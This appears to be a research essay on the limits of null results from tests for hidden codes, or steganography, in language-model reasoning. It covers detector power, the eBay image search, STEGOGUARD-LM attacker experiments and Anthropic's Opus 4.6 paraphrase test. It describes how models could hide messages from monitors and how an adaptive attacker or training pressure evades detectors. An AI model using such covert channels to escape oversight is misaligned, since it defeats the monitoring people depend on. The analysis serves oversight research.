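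Repeating the test helps only against codes the detector can pick up. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a code, split evenly between codes like the planted ones and codes that the detector flags no more often than innocent text. A long run of negative results can rule out the first kind but is no evidence against the second. The probability of a code therefore falls towards 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, and more tests with the same detector won't take it below that.

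### Why measured power does not carry over

A detector's power depends on the scheme it is used against, so measuring its power against one scheme doesn't guarantee any minimum against another. Against a perfectly secure scheme, any detector that reads only the text has power equal to its false-alarm rate.

More planted schemes would give a general guarantee only if researchers could draw them at random from the codes that training might produce. Even then, if a detector caught all six schemes in such a sample, the researchers could say with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 61% of such codes. In practice, researchers plant the schemes they can think of and program. Yan and colleagues note that most schemes that generate text can be adapted to large language models, while most detection methods have not been, so the available detectors may lag behind the available codes.

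The direction of the error is also unclear. A code that emerged on its own might be easier to destroy than a planted one, but Anwar and colleagues caution that it might combine several kinds of signal, including some that nobody has considered.

A large search for hidden messages in photographs ran into these problems. After news reports that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites, Provos and Honeyman downloaded two million images from eBay (*Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, 2001). Their detector checked whether certain neighbouring values in an image file were almost equally common, which is a side effect of hiding encrypted bits. It flagged about 17,000 images. They tried dictionary passwords on the 15,000 that seemed to have been made with a program called JPHide, and found no messages.

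Provos and Honeyman had first tested the detector on about 1,500 digital-camera photographs, where it raised no false alarms. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate on such photographs was at most about 0.2%. It flagged about 0.85% of the eBay images, more than four times that limit, and they think most of these were false alarms. They point out that many web images are of much lower quality than the test photographs. The error rate measured on the test photographs did not hold for the eBay images, even though the detector was the same.

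Their numbers also give a rough upper bound on how many images contained JPHide messages. On the test photographs, the detector caught 40% to 85% of these messages. Provos and Honeyman cite a study in which nearly 25% of passwords were easy to guess. If both figures apply to the eBay images, detection and password guessing together would find 10% to 21% of JPHide messages, so at most 14 to 30 of the two million images contained one. Their tests had no power to detect messages hidden with a newer program, OutGuess 0.2, so the search can't rule out that every image contained one.

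Provos and Honeyman included images containing hidden messages with known passwords in each password search, and the search found the messages. This showed that the password guessing worked, but not that the first detector would have flagged the right images.

They concluded that there was probably no significant use of steganography on the internet. They argued that even if most senders chose undetectable programs and strong passwords, a few would have been careless. This argument is reasonable for many independent senders but much weaker for a language model, because all its traces come from the same network. If the model has a code, it may use the same one every time, in which case there would be no careless minority for an auditor to catch.

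### Dependent traces, repeated tests and training

Traces may also not be independent, because they come from the same network. Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 traces by running 100 prompts 100 times each. If the prompt determines both whether the model hides a message and whether the detector can catch it, there are only 100 independent trials. At 80% power the bound becomes 3/80, or 3.75%, about a hundred times the figure for independent traces. *STEGOGUARD-LM* allows for this kind of dependence in its uncertainty estimates by resampling whole families of texts, keeping each original together with its encoded versions.

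Repeated testing weakens a null result if the auditor reports selectively. Suppose an auditor runs 20 detectors, each with 80% power and independent errors, on a trace that contains a message. The chance that at least one detector misses it is about 99%, so an auditor who reported only that detector could nearly always announce a clean result. Requiring a negative result from all 20 avoids this, but if each has a 1% false-alarm rate, a trace with no message would set off at least one alarm 18% of the time. The auditor can reduce these false alarms by raising every detector's threshold, but this also sacrifices some power.

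A correction for multiple comparisons can produce a null result. In one *STEGOGUARD-LM* experiment, a simulated attacker sent messages past a detector that triggered rewriting, and switched between hiding them in token choices and in synonyms whenever a message failed to arrive. After one switch, it delivered 19 bits per round across 48 texts, compared with 10 for an attacker that never switched. The gain was not statistically significant after correction for 27 comparisons, which is a reason to run a larger experiment but not evidence that switching has no effect.

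The same experiment shows how an attacker's adaptation undermines the detector's measured power. Every message that arrived intact used synonyms, the linguistic method that the detector was worse at catching. The attacker did not know the detector's scores or thresholds and chose its method only by whether its last message had arrived intact.

Training can have the same effect on a model. Suppose training is equally likely to produce either of two codes, and the detector catches the first 80% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Its average power is about 40%. If the developer penalises flagged traces, or discards flagged versions of the model and retrains, the surviving code will usually be the second, against which the same detector has only 1% power. A detector that the developer has never used in training or selection avoids this problem until the developer acts on its results.

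### Four claims and what they assume

A safety report might make any of the following claims after finding nothing.

| Claim | What it assumes | Can any method meet the assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| This scheme is absent. | The auditor has measured power against this scheme on similar traces. The traces are independent, and training has not taught the model to avoid the detector. | Yes, but only for rates above about 3/(n × power). No finite sample shows that the rate is zero. |
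| At most k bits pass. | The developer has a proven limit on how much the text can vary, or on how much a rewriting step preserves. | Yes for layout, and for messages independent of the prompt when the developer controls the sampler. Nobody has proved a useful limit for a language model that paraphrases reasoning. |
| The hidden content does not help on these tasks. | The suspected model and the sentinel both do their best and are equally good at reading ordinary text. The test includes every fact the message depends on. | Partly. Enough questions give a tight estimate of the measured gap, but nobody can prove that a model did its best or that no relevant fact is missing. |
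| Nothing is hidden. | The method covers every scheme, every key and every later use of the message. | Only for a text that would be the same whatever the model knew, which would be useless as reasoning. |

Establishing the first three claims does not help establish the fourth. A developer could prove that at most 12 bits of hidden information pass and still miss a message giving the line number of a flaw. Hidden content that does not help the model with mathematics might still reveal a password.

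### The Opus 4.6 result

The paraphrase-and-distil test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how reports of a null result can overstate it. Anthropic drew a cautious conclusion about mathematics tasks but gave the section a title that amounts to the fourth claim. A commentator, thezvi, then wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic uses the section to rule out steganography.

The experiment does not support the first claim in the table, because Anthropic reports no trial of the method on a planted code. The nearest substitute, the loan-summary test by Anwar and colleagues, shows that paraphrasing can fail but does not measure the method's power on mathematics. The experiment does not support the second claim either, because it measured accuracy rather than bits.

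The third claim comes closest, but the experiment tested new copies of the base model instead of Opus 4.6 itself. The card says that information lost in paraphrasing "didn't meaningfully contribute" to Opus 4.6's performance. That is a step beyond the data, because a base model might fail to learn a code that Opus 4.6 relied on. The strongest sentence the evidence allows is something like this:

*After training on 11,000 mathematics traces from an unfinished version of Opus 4.6, a copy of its base model scored about as well on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 as a copy trained on paraphrases of those traces, so the test found no sign that anything the paraphraser removed was important to what a base model learned from them.*

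Testing the procedure on a planted code would support a stronger claim. Anthropic could teach a model a code that adds a known number of points to its accuracy, put the model's traces through the whole procedure, and measure how much of that benefit the copy trained on paraphrases loses. Suppose the two copies of Opus 4.6's base model had scored the same, with a standard error of 3 points. The true difference could still be nearly 5 points. If the planted code had lost 80% of its benefit in the test, a similar code in Opus 4.6 could add at most about 6 points. If it had lost only 20%, the limit would be about 25 points.

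A negative finding also depends on which traces were analyzed. In the earlier experiment described in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, researchers dropped both versions of a trace when the paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, which happened about 10% of the time. This is a sensible way to remove bad paraphrases, but if a code added many extra words that the paraphraser cut, the filter would discard some of the traces that might have revealed it.

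The system card also reports that Anthropic tried to keep the content of Opus 4.6's reasoning traces from directly influencing rewards in reinforcement learning, although an error let it do so in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. The model had learned, too, from reasoning that earlier Claude models wrote, mostly Opus 4.5. A code could therefore have developed during reinforcement learning or passed to Opus 4.6 from an earlier model by imitation. To report a null result fully, researchers would need to state which of these routes their test could have detected.

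### When null results help and when they mislead

A null result can be good evidence about a particular way a model might acquire a code, provided the experiment could have produced a positive result. In the study by Schulz and colleagues, the same reinforcement learning quickly taught the same model hidden messaging and illegible reasoning, so a broken training set-up does not explain its failure to learn steganographic reasoning. They also let the model invent its own scheme, in case theirs was awkward. It again learned the two simpler behaviours quickly, but its steganographic reasoning ended just above chance.

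The model's success on the packing problem shows that these failures apply only to certain schemes and tasks. A developer can use this to decide which kinds of work to watch more closely.

Testing for simple codes may also be worthwhile, even though cleverer ones exist, because training may well produce a simple one first. Running the same test on every new model could catch it early, especially if codes emerge gradually, as Anthropic expects. But a series of negative results is weaker evidence than it seems if every test uses a similar paraphraser, because a code that survives one paraphraser may also survive the others.

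A null result is dangerous when people act as though it covered more than it did. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, rewriting every text destroyed 103 of the 104 synonym messages, but rewriting only the texts that the strict detector flagged destroyed just one. A more sensitive setting destroyed 72 but also rewrote 35 of the 104 clean texts. The rewriting worked equally well each time it ran, but selective rewriting gave less protection because the system treated unflagged texts as safe.

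A developer may drop other safeguards because of a published null result. The result deserves that much weight only if the test has caught planted codes similar to the ones the developer fears. Without such a trial, a reader who thought there was a 10% chance that the reasoning contained a hidden code has little reason to change that estimate much.
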